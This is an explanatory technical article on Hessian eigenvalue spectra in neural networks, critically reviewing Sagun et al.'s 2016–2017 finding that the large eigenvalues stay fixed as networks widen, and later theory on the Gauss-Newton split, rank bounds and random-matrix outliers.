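# Hessian spectra at the end of training across model sizes: Sagun et al. (2017) and later tests

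## What the Hessian spectrum is and what it means for two spectra to be similar

The Hessian of a neural network's loss is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the network's parameters. It describes how the loss curves around the current parameter values. Its eigenvalues, which together form its spectrum, give the curvature along a set of mutually perpendicular directions. Researchers use the spectrum to study how fast and how stably a network can train, and how flat the loss is where training stops.

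A network with more parameters has a larger Hessian and therefore more eigenvalues. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) reported that when they widened a small network and trained it on the same data, the largest eigenvalues did not change in number or size, and the additional eigenvalues clustered near zero.

Whether later measurements agree with this depends a good deal on what "the same spectrum" means and when in training one measures it.

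### Curvature with two parameters

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly the weights on connections between its units. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, usually as an average over them. The gradient is the list of the loss's first derivatives, one per parameter. At each step, gradient descent, the basic training method, multiplies the gradient by a chosen constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

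The loss L = ½(20x² + y²), for example, has two parameters, x and y. Its gradient is (20x, y), and its Hessian is the two-by-two diagonal matrix with entries 20 and 1. Moving 0.1 from the minimum along x raises the loss by 0.1, while the same move along y raises it by 0.005. The eigenvalues are 20 for the steep direction, x, and 1 for the flatter direction, y.

In general, an eigenvector of the Hessian H is a direction v for which Hv = λv, and λ is its eigenvalue. These directions need not line up with individual parameters. The matrix with rows (10.5, 9.5) and (9.5, 10.5) also has eigenvalues 20 and 1. Its steep direction raises both parameters together, and its flat direction raises one while lowering the other. Neither 20 nor 1 appears among the entries, so one has to compute the eigenvalues to find these curvatures.

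Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use a quadratic with these same two eigenvalues to explain why the largest one matters for training. Each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so gradient descent diverges in that direction when λ exceeds 2/η. At η = 0.09, the factor in the steep direction is −0.8, and the parameters overshoot the minimum by less each time. At η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and the oscillation grows without limit even though the flat direction still converges.

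Near any given point, a quadratic approximates the loss of a real network, even though the loss itself is not quadratic. The matrix of that quadratic is the Hessian at that point. The Hessian depends on the loss function, the data and the parameters, so it changes during training.

### Bulk, outliers and negative eigenvalues

A network with M parameters has an M-by-M Hessian, which has M eigenvalues. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, 2016) uses small image classifiers with 784 input pixels, one hidden layer of k units and ten outputs, so M = (784 + 1)k + 10(k + 1). Ten hidden units give 7,960 parameters and seventy give 55,660.

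After training, the great majority of the eigenvalues of such a network lie close to zero. This is the bulk. A few large positive eigenvalues, the outliers, stand apart from it, and the largest of all is the sharpness. (Some authors use "sharpness" for other quantities related to how well a network generalizes; Cohen and colleagues reserve it for the largest eigenvalue, and that is the sense here.)

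The border between bulk and outliers is partly a matter of convention, so a count of outliers is hard to interpret without knowing the cutoff. In the appendix to their 2017 paper, Sagun and colleagues counted outliers in three ways: by the widest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, by the largest ratio between neighbours, and by a threshold at the bend of the ranked plot. For one network trained on data with 20 clusters, the gap method gave 4 outliers and the other two gave 21.

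A negative eigenvalue marks a direction along which the loss curves downward. Trained networks usually have some, so they are not at an exact local minimum. In the small networks that Sagun et al. (2017) studied, the negative eigenvalues were orders of magnitude smaller in absolute value than the large positive ones. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, also found negative eigenvalues in a language model with 150 million parameters.

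### How to probe a matrix too large to store

The Hessian of the 7,960-parameter network has about 63 million entries, which any laptop can hold. The Hessian of the 55,660-parameter network has 3.1 billion. The language model of Meterez and colleagues has 168 million parameters, including the layers that convert between words and vectors, so its Hessian has about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take more than 100 petabytes.

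The Hessian-vector product, which is the Hessian times a chosen vector v, avoids this problem. It is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v, so it can be computed from gradients alone. A simple way to approximate it is to compute the gradient at the current point and at a point a small distance r along v, subtract the first from the second, and divide by r. The approximation is inaccurate if r is too large, because it then includes curvature away from the current point, or too small, because rounding error then distorts the difference between two nearly equal gradients. *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1993) removes the need to choose r by differentiating the gradient computation itself, which gives the exact product with about as much computation as one gradient evaluation.

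In practice, Hessian-vector products take somewhat more computation than this. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts found that each took two to three times as much as a gradient in JAX, and four to five times as much in PyTorch for two transformer models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) returns to the finite-difference method, with one gradient on either side of the current point, because it suits models whose parameters are spread across many processors. Each product then requires two gradient passes. The paper applies the method to a model with 120 billion parameters.

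In the two-parameter loss, we can find the sharpness by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian. The vector (1, 1) becomes (20, 1), then (400, 1), then (8000, 1). It turns towards the steep direction, and its length grows by a factor that approaches 20, the sharpness. Related methods find the next few eigenvalues. For a small network, we can compute the whole Hessian and get every eigenvalue. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives one column, so a network with 7,960 parameters needs 7,960 products.

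Computing every eigenvalue is infeasible for a large model, so researchers estimate the distribution of eigenvalues instead. They most often use stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which only requires multiplying the Hessian by vectors, starting from random ones. The result is a density, which gives the proportion of eigenvalues in each range and must be multiplied by the number of parameters to get a count. Because the method produces proportions, it makes them the default way to compare models.

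### Similar by rank, by fraction or in form

Two networks' spectra are similar by rank if their k-th largest eigenvalues are about the same for every k under consideration. In a comparison of the top 120 eigenvalues, for example, k runs from 1 to 120. The comparison does not depend on the total number of eigenvalues in each spectrum.

Similarity by fraction means that the same proportion of eigenvalues lies below any given value in both networks. A larger network then has more eigenvalues of every size, in proportion to its number of parameters.

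Similarity of form is a looser standard that requires only that the two spectra have the same shape after rescaling. The usual case is a power law, in which the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−α), so a plot of eigenvalue against rank is a straight line on log-log axes. Two such spectra have the same form if they share the exponent α, even if the eigenvalues of one are much larger. In *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) report power laws in both well-trained image networks and language models, which is a finding about form.

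These definitions conflict when the networks differ in size. If the 7,960-parameter network has ten large eigenvalues, the number that the 55,660-parameter network should have depends on the definition.

| If the spectra match | Large eigenvalues among 7,960 | Large eigenvalues among 55,660 |
|---|---|---|
| by rank | 10 (0.126%) | 10 (0.018%) |
| by fraction | 10 (0.126%) | about 70 (0.126%) |

Both rows describe "a spectrum that does not depend on model size", but at most one can be true of a given pair of networks.

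Two spectra can follow the same power law whether they match by rank or by fraction. Say the larger network has seven times as many parameters as the smaller one, whose k-th largest eigenvalue is C/k for some constant C. If the spectra match by rank, the larger network's k-th eigenvalue is also C/k. If they match by fraction, it is about 7C/k. The exponent is 1 in both cases, but matching by fraction makes the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue) about seven times larger. The largest learning rate at which plain gradient descent is stable on the local quadratic is then about seven times smaller. A learning rate carried over from the small network is therefore safe if the spectra match by rank, but may make training diverge if they match by fraction.

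Coarse measurement also hides the difference between the two spectra. If each network has ten large eigenvalues, 99.87% of one spectrum and 99.98% of the other lie outside the large group, and the two look the same on an ordinary plot of proportions. Any two networks whose eigenvalues are mostly near zero will almost always roughly match by fraction, so the test has to be fine enough to resolve the top tenth of a percent of eigenvalues.

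The literature is also inconsistent in how it words these comparisons. Sagun and colleagues write in their overview that a larger network "doesn't affect the density of large eigenvalues", but their experiment compares eigenvalues by rank and finds that the number of large ones stays fixed, so their proportion falls as the network grows. For the negative eigenvalues, the same paper switches to percentages and finds that their share of the spectrum stays about constant. The 2017 result therefore combines similarity by rank at the top of the spectrum with similarity by fraction at the bottom. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, inferred that the "density" of Hessian eigenvalues is roughly independent of model size. This is most naturally read as similarity by fraction, which is a different claim about the large eigenvalues.

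### What counts as the end of training

In theory, training ends at a critical point, where the gradient is zero, but in practice it rarely gets there. In one of the 2016 experiments, the gradient norm at the end was about 10⁻⁴, and Sagun and colleagues noted that, strictly speaking, training had not converged to a critical point. For larger models, the gradient may not even approach zero. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked gradient norms during training on the ImageNet image collection and of the language model GPT-2. The norms hardly fell while the optimizers kept making progress, and on ImageNet they rose.

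Researchers therefore stop by some other rule. Some train every network for the same number of steps. Others stop at saturation, the point after which the loss no longer falls by a meaningful amount. Language-model developers more often fix the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. Meterez and colleagues trained their 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter, and lowered the learning rate on a schedule tied to that total. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a larger model also trains on more data.

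For a single network, the choice of when to stop training may matter little. Meterez and colleagues found no significant change in the spectrum between the halfway point and the end of the training budget. The choice matters more when comparing networks of different sizes, because they train at different speeds. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models reach a given loss in fewer steps. The larger model is therefore further along after an equal number of steps, and has had fewer updates at equal loss. If each model trains until its own loss stops falling, the two stop at different losses.

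The spectrum can change greatly during training. Cohen and colleagues trained an image network using gradient descent with extremely small steps, and its sharpness, or top Hessian eigenvalue, rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, they found that sharpness typically drops again late in training as the network's predictions become more confident. Two networks following the same training path could therefore have quite different top eigenvalues if one were measured slightly later in training than the other.

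The 2017 size comparison used equal step sizes and equal numbers of steps, and Sagun et al. report that their runs continued well past saturation. For networks that small, stopping after a fixed number of steps and stopping at convergence probably lead to much the same state. The two rules lead to different states in language models. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the most efficient use of a fixed amount of computation there is to train a very large model and stop well short of convergence.

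## The measurements of 2016 and 2017

The claim about network size goes back to a 2016 note by Sagun and colleagues. They computed every eigenvalue of the Hessian for small trained networks and looked at how the histogram changed with network size. This led to two conjectures, which Sagun et al. (2017) tested. The first is that adding parameters while the data stay fixed enlarges the bulk but does not change the outliers, and the second is that changing the data while the network size stays fixed affects only the outliers.

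### Handwritten digits and Gaussian blobs

The main example in the 2016 note used 1,000 randomly chosen images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The network had 784 inputs, k hidden units and ten outputs, one per digit. The hidden units were ReLUs, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero for negative ones. The loss was cross-entropy, and each gradient descent step used all 1,000 images. After training converged, Sagun and colleagues computed the exact Hessian and plotted a histogram of its eigenvalues, then did the same for larger k. Nearly all the eigenvalues lay at or very near zero, and adding hidden units only sharpened the peak there. The note gives histograms but doesn't list the eigenvalues, so its MNIST evidence that the outliers stay in place is qualitative.

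The note also describes the architecture inconsistently, with two hidden layers in one sentence and one in the next. The caption's formula for the number of parameters includes a term, (k + 1)k, that would belong to a second hidden layer. For k = 10, the formula gives 8,070 parameters with that term and 7,960 without it. The smallest network in the 2017 size comparison has 7,960 parameters, so at least that experiment used one hidden layer.

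To test how much the spectrum depends on the data, Sagun and colleagues kept the architecture and replaced the digits with random patterns. The eigenvalue histograms looked very different from those for digits, both at random initialization and after training.

The other experiments in the note used points in the plane drawn from two Gaussian blobs, which are round clouds of normally distributed points, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The networks had two hidden layers of 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 units each, for a total of 18, 74, 162, 282 or 434 parameters. After training, every network had two eigenvalues separate from the bulk, and the extra parameters in larger networks only added eigenvalues at and near zero. If the number of isolated eigenvalues had grown in proportion to the number of parameters, the largest network would have had about 48. The networks are tiny, but the largest has 24 times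 as many parameters as the smallest, a wider range than in the 2017 comparison.

The split into outliers and bulk also appeared when Sagun and colleagues trained on the same blobs with squared error instead of cross-entropy as the loss. They computed the Hessian repeatedly during training and found that its eigenvalues increasingly concentrated at zero.

They then trained one network on the blobs about 5,000 times from different random starting points and plotted how much the largest eigenvalue varied. They used this variation as a baseline for the next test, in which they widened the two blobs until the blobs overlapped. The top two eigenvalues grew by clearly more than the variation between runs. The weights had similar norms throughout, so larger weights cannot fully account for the growth. Gradient descent still reached a low loss, but the network could no longer separate the blobs perfectly.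 The size of the outliers therefore depends on how hard the data are to classify, even when the number of classes stays at two.

### Four networks on the same thousand digits

For the 2017 size comparison, Sagun and colleagues trained four networks, with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units, on the same sample of 1,000 MNIST images. All four used the same step size and number of iterations. Each additional hidden unit adds 795 parameters.

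| Hidden units | Parameters | Parameters per training image | Top 120 eigenvalues as a share of the spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,960 | 8 | 1.5% |
| 30 | 23,860 | 24 | 0.50% |
| 50 | 39,760 | 40 | 0.30% |
| 70 | 55,660 | 56 | 0.22% |

Every network here has more parameters than there are training images, so the comparison is between over-parametrized networks of different sizes.

One plot shows the 120 largest eigenvalues of each network in order of rank, on a vertical axis marked up to 0.08. The claim that 47,700 extra parameters changed neither the number nor the size of the large eigenvalues is based on the agreement of the four curves. This agreement is some evidence for the claim, because if large eigenvalues made up the same fraction of each spectrum instead, the largest network's curve would be stretched sevenfold along the horizontal axis relative to the smallest network's,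 and the difference would be easy to see. The plot is less informative about the smaller of the 120 eigenvalues, because an eigenvalue of 0.0005 is indistinguishable from zero on a linear axis that runs to 0.08.

A separate plot shows the negative eigenvalues, with the share of the spectrum on the horizontal axis instead of the rank. The axis is labeled "percentage" and its marks run to 0.014, but these must be fractions, since 0.014% of the smallest network's 7,960 eigenvalues is about one eigenvalue. The plot therefore covers the lowest 1.4% of each spectrum, about 111 eigenvalues in the smallest network and 779 in the largest. Here too the curves agree, so the largest network has about seven times as many negative eigenvalues of any given size as the smallest. The most negative eigenvalues are roughly −0.00007, about a thousandth of the size of the largest positive ones.

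In the first version of the paper, Sagun and colleagues explain why they used two kinds of axis. They expected new neurons to enlarge the bulk proportionally but leave the number of outliers unchanged, because the outliers depend on the data. The curves support both expectations, since the negative eigenvalues match across model sizes when plotted by fraction and the large positive ones match when plotted by rank. The abstract's statement that more parameters merely scale "the bulk of the spectrum" fits both results only if "scale" means that the bulk gains eigenvalues, not that its eigenvalues become larger.

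The two plots together leave out about 98% of the largest network's eigenvalues. Sagun and colleagues computed these too, and the histograms in the 2016 note suggest that they lie close to zero. But neither plot shows whether the small positive eigenvalues keep the same distribution as the network grows.

### Do the outliers count the classes?

In the complementary experiment, Sagun and colleagues changed the data. They placed k random Gaussian clusters in a 100-dimensional space, with k equal to 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50, and trained a network to identify each point's cluster. The network had two hidden layers of 30 units and one output per cluster. They tried ReLU units and tanh units, which replace ReLU's sharp corner with a smooth S-shaped curve. They trained with both full-batch gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random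 part of the data, called a batch. In some runs they multiplied the initial covariance of the clusters by ten.

Sagun and colleagues' table of counts does not fully support the statement in their final version that the large eigenvalues above the gap "match exactly the number of classes". Each cell below gives the number of outliers by the gap, ratio and threshold methods, in that order. There are no threshold counts for tanh.

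| Setting | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, full batch | 2, 3 | 2, 17 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 | not listed |
| ReLU, full batch | 3, 4, 2 | 6, 7, 5 | 11, 12, 10 | 4, 21, 21 | 50, 51, 49 |
| ReLU, SGD | 3, 4, 2 | 6, 7, 7 | 2, 14, 15 | 2, 3, 21 | 50, 51, 49 |
| ReLU, SGD, covariance × 10 | 2, 4, 2 | 5, 6, 5 | 2, 11, 9 | 20, 21, 19 | 50, 51, 49 |

In the 15 ReLU runs, the gap and threshold methods each give exactly k six times, and the ratio method never does. In the first version, Sagun and colleagues also mark counts one away from k. If those counts pass too, the gap method succeeds 11 times, the threshold method 13 times and the ratio method 7 times. The phrase "roughly k", which Sagun (2017) used in *Over-Parametrization in Deep Learning*, the slides for a talk that November, describes these results better.

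Some of the misses are probably due to the counting method more than the spectrum. For 20 clusters and plain SGD, the gap method finds 2 outliers and the threshold method finds 21. The widest gap in that spectrum must lie between the second and third eigenvalues, well inside the group that the threshold method counts as outliers. Looking for the widest gap will fail whenever the outliers are spread out. The threshold method sets its cutoff by searching for the bend in the plot. That cutoff ranges from 0.002 to 0.015 across the runs, so someone who expects k outliers has some freedom to find about k.

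For the tanh networks, neither method gives a count of large eigenvalues that clearly matches the number of clusters. The gap count rises only from 2 to 3 as the number of clusters rises from 2 to 20, and the ratio count rises to 17 for 5 clusters, then falls to 4 for 10. A spectrum with no clear gap between large and small eigenvalues could produce these counts even if the number of large eigenvalues were growing.

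The table also allows a check that needs no cutoff. It lists the mean eigenvalue of each network, and the mean times the number of parameters is the sum of all the eigenvalues. For the ReLU networks trained on the full batch, that sum rises from 0.029 with 2 clusters to 0.64 with 50. Divided by the number of clusters, it stays between 0.0128 and 0.0143 in all five runs. This is just what one would expect if each cluster added one outlier of about the same size. The regularity is weaker elsewhere. Under plain SGD the sum per cluster falls by more than half between 2 and 50 clusters, and with the larger covariance it falls by about nine-tenths. (The table's standard deviations are unusable. They equal the means in every row, although 49 eigenvalues above 0.002 in a spectrum of 5,510 already imply a standard deviation more than twice the listed one.)

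Even in the cleanest runs, it is hard to tell whether the number of outliers depends on the number of clusters, classes or outputs, because the networks have one output per cluster and all three increase together. One could separate them by putting several clusters in each class, or by giving the network more outputs than there are classes. The number of parameters also increases, from 4,022 with 2 outputs to 5,510 with 50, but given the size comparison, this probably matters little.

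A smaller experiment in the first version shows why the claim about model size must specify that the data stay fixed. Sagun and colleagues trained logistic regression, which has no hidden layer and one parameter per input, on two Gaussian blobs. They found a single outlier, at 92.7 when the ratio of parameters to examples was 0.02, at 454.4 when it was 1, and at 819.5 when it was 2. The outlier grew with the number of parameters, but this model can gain a parameter only if the data gain a dimension, so the result does not contradict the finding for widened networks.

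### Batch size

In the final version of the paper, Sagun and colleagues tested whether the data alone determine the outliers or the training algorithm also affects them. They trained a small convolutional network with batches of 10 examples and with batches of 512. The network trained with large batches had larger positive eigenvalues at the end of training.

The plot in Sagun's slides shows the 40 largest eigenvalues for the two batch sizes on an axis that runs to 20, while the corresponding axis in the size comparison stops at 0.08. The architectures differ, and the step sizes may too, so the contrast is weak evidence for any single cause. Still, it is hard to reconcile with reading "the outliers depend on the data" as a claim that the data determine the outliers' size. All the experiments better fit the narrower reading that changing the data moves the outliers but widening the network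 does not, provided the architecture type and training procedure are held constant.

The batch experiment addressed a dispute about whether small batches find wider, and therefore better, minima than large ones. Sagun and colleagues ran a further test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using a stripped-down version of the image classifier AlexNet. They trained for 25,000 steps with batches of 1,000, then for another 25,000 with batches of 32 at the same learning rate. At the switch the loss jumped and the accuracy fell, as if the network were leaving one minimum for another, but the accuracy ended slightly higher than before the switch. They found no barrier in the loss along the straight line between the end points of the two phases.

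Sagun et al. (2017) concluded that both points belong to the same basin, and suggested that other seemingly separate solutions might also be connected through flat regions. They did not report Hessian eigenvalues for AlexNet. If solutions with different curvature can lie in one connected region, the largest eigenvalues describe only the point where training stopped, so comparing model sizes requires stopping the networks at comparable points.

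### The limits of the size comparison

The paper's account of when training stopped changed between versions. In June 2017, Sagun and colleagues wrote that they trained all four networks with the same step size until they met "a sufficient stopping condition", which they did not specify. In the final version, from May 2018, they wrote that they trained every network for the same number of iterations. The two descriptions are compatible if the iteration count was the stopping condition. The first version does not report the loss each network reached.

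Other changes between the versions affect the emphasis more than the results. Both use the same four network sizes. The final version states the hidden widths and adds the Hessian comparison of batch sizes. It also moves the table of outlier counts to the appendix and puts the stronger sentence about an exact match in the main text. The class experiment therefore looks neater to someone who reads only the main text of the final version than to a reader of the first version.

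Neither version gives the value of the shared step size. Gradient descent can itself hold the sharpness near a level that the step size sets, so a shared step size is a possible cause of similar top eigenvalues. The role of the initial weights is also unclear. In the 2016 note, Sagun and colleagues drew them with the same standard deviation in all the experiments, whereas common practice is to make initial weights smaller as layers become wider. The first version of the 2017 paper does not describe the initialization for the size comparison.

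The paper also has no numerical measure of how similar the four spectra are, such as the average relative difference between eigenvalues of the same rank. Readers have to judge the overlap of the curves by eye, on a linear axis that emphasizes the few largest eigenvalues.

Sagun and colleagues also did not repeat the size comparison with different random starting points. They had found in 2016 that the top eigenvalue varies between runs on the blob data, and Sagun's slides describe a version with 50,000 repetitions, but those repetitions kept the network size fixed. Without several runs at each width, one cannot tell whether a small difference between two of the MNIST curves comes from the width or from chance, or whether chance has hidden a real trend.

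All four MNIST networks had one hidden layer, so the experiment tested the effect of width but not depth. The blob and cluster networks all had two hidden layers. The size comparison also used a single dataset with ten classes.

The largest network has only seven times as many parameters as the smallest. That range is enough to rule out that the number of outliers grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but a slow trend could go unnoticed. For example, if the sharpness grew as the tenth root of the number of parameters, it would rise by only 21% from the smallest network to the largest, and variation between runs might hide this increase. Over a millionfold increase in parameters, the same trend would make the sharpness four times as large.

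## Why added parameters might leave the large eigenvalues unchanged

To explain their result, Sagun and colleagues split the Hessian into two matrices and argued that one of them is negligible late in training. The other is a sum of rank-one terms, one per training example, so it has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are examples, regardless of network size. They reasoned that if the data also fall into a few tight clusters, most of those eigenvalues should be small, leaving about one large eigenvalue per class.

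Each step needs conditions that the 2017 experiments only partly meet. Even if all three steps hold, they limit only the number of large eigenvalues. In later theory, the size of these eigenvalues depends on how the weights scale with width.

### Splitting the Hessian

Let f(w) be the network's output for one training example, as a function of the parameters w, and let ℓ be the loss as a function of that output. Suppose for now that the output is a single number. The gradient of ℓ(f(w)) is ℓ′(f)∇f, and differentiating again with the product rule gives

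ℓ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f.

The left-hand term, averaged over the N training examples, is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It uses only first derivatives of the output, and it has no negative eigenvalues if ℓ is convex, because ℓ″ is then never negative. The right-hand term, the remainder, contains the curvature of the output, weighted by the slope of the loss.

A simple example is a network that multiplies its input by b and then by a. For input 1 and target 1, the squared-error loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a = 1 and b = 0.5, the Gauss-Newton matrix has eigenvalues 1.25 and 0, and the remainder of the Hessian has eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5. The two matrices add up to a Hessian with eigenvalues 1 and 0.25. At a = b = 1, the error is zero, so the remainder is also zero and the Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, with eigenvalues 2 and 0.

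This network has a remainder even though it has no nonlinear units, because a and b multiply each other. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026) point out in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* that ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, do not remove the remainder either.

### Is the remainder negligible?

With squared error, ℓ′ is the prediction error, so the remainder disappears once the network fits every example. Sagun and colleagues wanted an argument that also covers an imperfect fit. At a critical point the average gradient is zero, but ℓ′ can be nonzero for individual examples. They argued that one can still ignore the remainder if ℓ′ and ∇²f are uncorrelated across examples. The average of their product is then the product of their averages, which is small if ℓ′ averages to about zero.

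In classification, whether the slopes can average to zero depends on what one calls the output. Sagun and colleagues chose the probability p that the network assigns to the correct label, which makes the loss −log p. The slope of this loss is −1/p, which is always −1 or lower, so the slopes cannot average to zero. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, criticize this choice. The resulting matrix satisfies the formal definition of a Gauss-Newton matrix, but it goes to zero as the network fits the data, while the Hessian generally does not. They propose allowing only choices of output for which the slope can reach zero. The usual choice is the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities.

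Suppose a two-class network has one logit z and gives the correct label a probability p of 0.99. The second derivative of the loss with respect to z is p(1 − p) = 0.0099. If z is the output, all of this belongs to the Gauss-Newton matrix. If p is the output, the Gauss-Newton part is (1 − p)² = 0.0001 and the other 0.0098 goes into the remainder, so the argument would discard 99% of the curvature it is meant to explain.

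Sagun and colleagues also had indirect evidence that the remainder is small. Negative eigenvalues can come only from the remainder, and the ones they measured were tiny. They noted that this inference fails if the remainder contributes asymmetrically, as it does with p as the output, where its contribution in the example above is positive. The evidence is more useful for the split with logits. Even there, with cross-entropy, the weights on both parts shrink in proportion to 1 − p as the network becomes confident, so the remainder goes to zero but its share of the Hessian may not.

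### How many eigenvalues can be nonzero?

The matrix ∇f ∇fᵀ turns every vector into a multiple of ∇f, so it has rank one and a single nonzero eigenvalue. A Gauss-Newton matrix for M parameters is a sum of N such matrices, so its rank is at most N and at least M − N of its eigenvalues are zero.

For the 1,000 images in the size comparison, the limit is 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues if the output is the probability of the correct label. If the output is the ten logits, the limit is 9,000, because adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, so each image can contribute only nine.

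| Hidden units | Parameters | Guaranteed zeros, probability as output | Guaranteed zeros, ten logits as output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,960 | 6,960 | none |
| 30 | 23,860 | 22,860 | 14,860 |
| 50 | 39,760 | 38,760 | 30,760 |
| 70 | 55,660 | 54,660 | 46,660 |

So the split with the strong bound approximates the Hessian poorly, and the other split, though a good approximation, has a bound that doesn't constrain the smallest network.

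The number of examples is probably not the main reason for the bulk. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking*, reports that the bulk persists when examples far outnumber parameters. It persists even for the expected loss, which averages over the whole data distribution, so no limit based on the number of examples applies.

The architecture gives a better bound. In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) studied deep linear networks (several layers, no nonlinear units) trained with squared error. They proved that the Gauss-Newton matrix has rank q(r + K − q), where r is the number of independent directions in the input data, K is the number of outputs, and q is the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths. With 784 independent input directions, ten outputs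 and at least ten units in every hidden layer, the rank is 7,840, and widening the layers further doesn't change it.

Before convergence the remainder adds to this. The rank of the full Hessian then grows with the sum of the hidden widths, whereas the number of parameters grows with the products of neighbouring widths. For one hidden layer of h units without biases, the formula of Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann gives 7,740 + 20h. That is all 7,940 eigenvalues for ten hidden units, but only 9,140 out of 55,580 for seventy. (They proved a slightly higher upper bound and found numerically that this formula is exact.)

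Nonlinear networks have many additional eigenvalues that are tiny but not zero. To see whether these matter, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann took a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units and kept only as many top eigenvectors as the linear formula allows. This reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002%. They could prove only a much weaker result for ReLU networks, roughly one zero eigenvalue per active hidden unit.

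If the linear formula is a good guide, the share of non-negligible eigenvalues falls as a network widens, so whole spectra can't be similar by fraction. This doesn't imply that they are similar by rank, because a formula for the Hessian's rank doesn't give the sizes of its eigenvalues. Also, 7,840 is far more than the handful of outliers that Sagun and colleagues found.

A similar count does explain why the negative eigenvalues kept a constant share of the spectrum in Sagun et al. (2017). In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the remainder (the Hessian minus the Gauss-Newton matrix) links a hidden unit's incoming weights only to the same unit's outgoing weights. The slopes of the loss with respect to the ten logits sum to zero, so each hidden unit can contribute at most nine negative eigenvalues to the remainder, and adding the Gauss-Newton matrix cannot create more. Each hidden unit brings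 795 parameters, so at most 1.1% of the eigenvalues are negative, whatever the width. The 2017 plot covers the lowest 1.4% of eigenvalues and therefore includes all the negative ones.

### Why about one large eigenvalue per class?

If all the examples in a class have nearly the same gradient ∇f, their rank-one matrices nearly coincide, and the class contributes one large eigenvalue. Variation within classes contributes only small eigenvalues. The number of large eigenvalues then does not depend on the number of parameters, provided the gradients cluster as tightly in a wide network as in a narrow one.

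This again assumes a single output per example. With C logits, each class can contribute C − 1 eigenvalues even if all its examples are alike. Ten classes can therefore contribute 90 eigenvalues, so something else must make most of them small.

Theory for linear networks also gives a count of large eigenvalues closer to the square of the number of classes. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) analyzes deep linear networks whose layers share r nonzero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions) of similar size. The Gauss-Newton matrix then has r² dominant eigenvalues, which are larger than the other nonzero ones by a factor of about the number of layers. With r = 10, 784 inputs and ten outputs, there are 100 dominant eigenvalues and 7,740 smaller nonzero ones, at any hidden width. The gap between the two groups comes from the network's depth and would exist even if the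 data had no clusters.

Outliers can also appear in untrained networks. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, gave random weights to networks with ten outputs and used Gaussian noise as input, so the data had no clusters. They found ten large eigenvalues, matching the number of outputs. In the squared-error case, the corresponding directions are combinations of the average gradients of the ten outputs, and subtracting each output's mean over the data removes these eigenvalues. Training may well add outliers that reflect the classes, but finding as many outliers as classes does not by itself show that clusters in the data cause them.

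Arjevani proposes an explanation for the cluster experiments of 2016 and 2017. It starts from a slightly altered problem, such as one without the last layer's biases, in which the Hessian is exactly symmetric. The symmetry makes many eigenvalues equal, including a large group at zero. Returning to the original problem slightly breaks the symmetry, and the equal eigenvalues in each group spread out into a cluster. With k classes, a group of k − 1 equal eigenvalues splits into k − 1 separate outliers. This fits the 49 outliers that Sagun and colleagues counted with their threshold method for 50 clusters in every ReLU setting. The explanation applies to networks of fixed, finite size and does not require more parameters than examples. It relates the number of outliers to the number of classes, but similarity by rank also requires the outliers' sizes to agree.

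### Random matrices and the edge of the bulk

Sagun and colleagues also drew on random-matrix theory. The Gauss-Newton matrix is an average of terms gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the output on the i-th example, scaled by the square root of ℓ″. It has the same form as a sample covariance matrix, which statisticians use to estimate how the entries of a random vector vary together. Because the sample is finite, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix differ from those of the true covariance.

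In the simplest case, the M entries of each vector are independent with mean zero and variance 1, so every eigenvalue of the true covariance is 1. But if M and N grow together with a fixed ratio α = M/N, the nonzero eigenvalues of the sample covariance follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, which spreads them between (1 − √α)² and (1 + √α)². Sampling noise alone can therefore produce a wide bulk.

Now let one direction have a larger variance v. By a 2005 theorem of Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, this direction produces an outlier eigenvalue only if v exceeds 1 + √α, and the outlier then sits at v(1 + α/(v − 1)). Below this threshold, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk, as it would without the larger variance.

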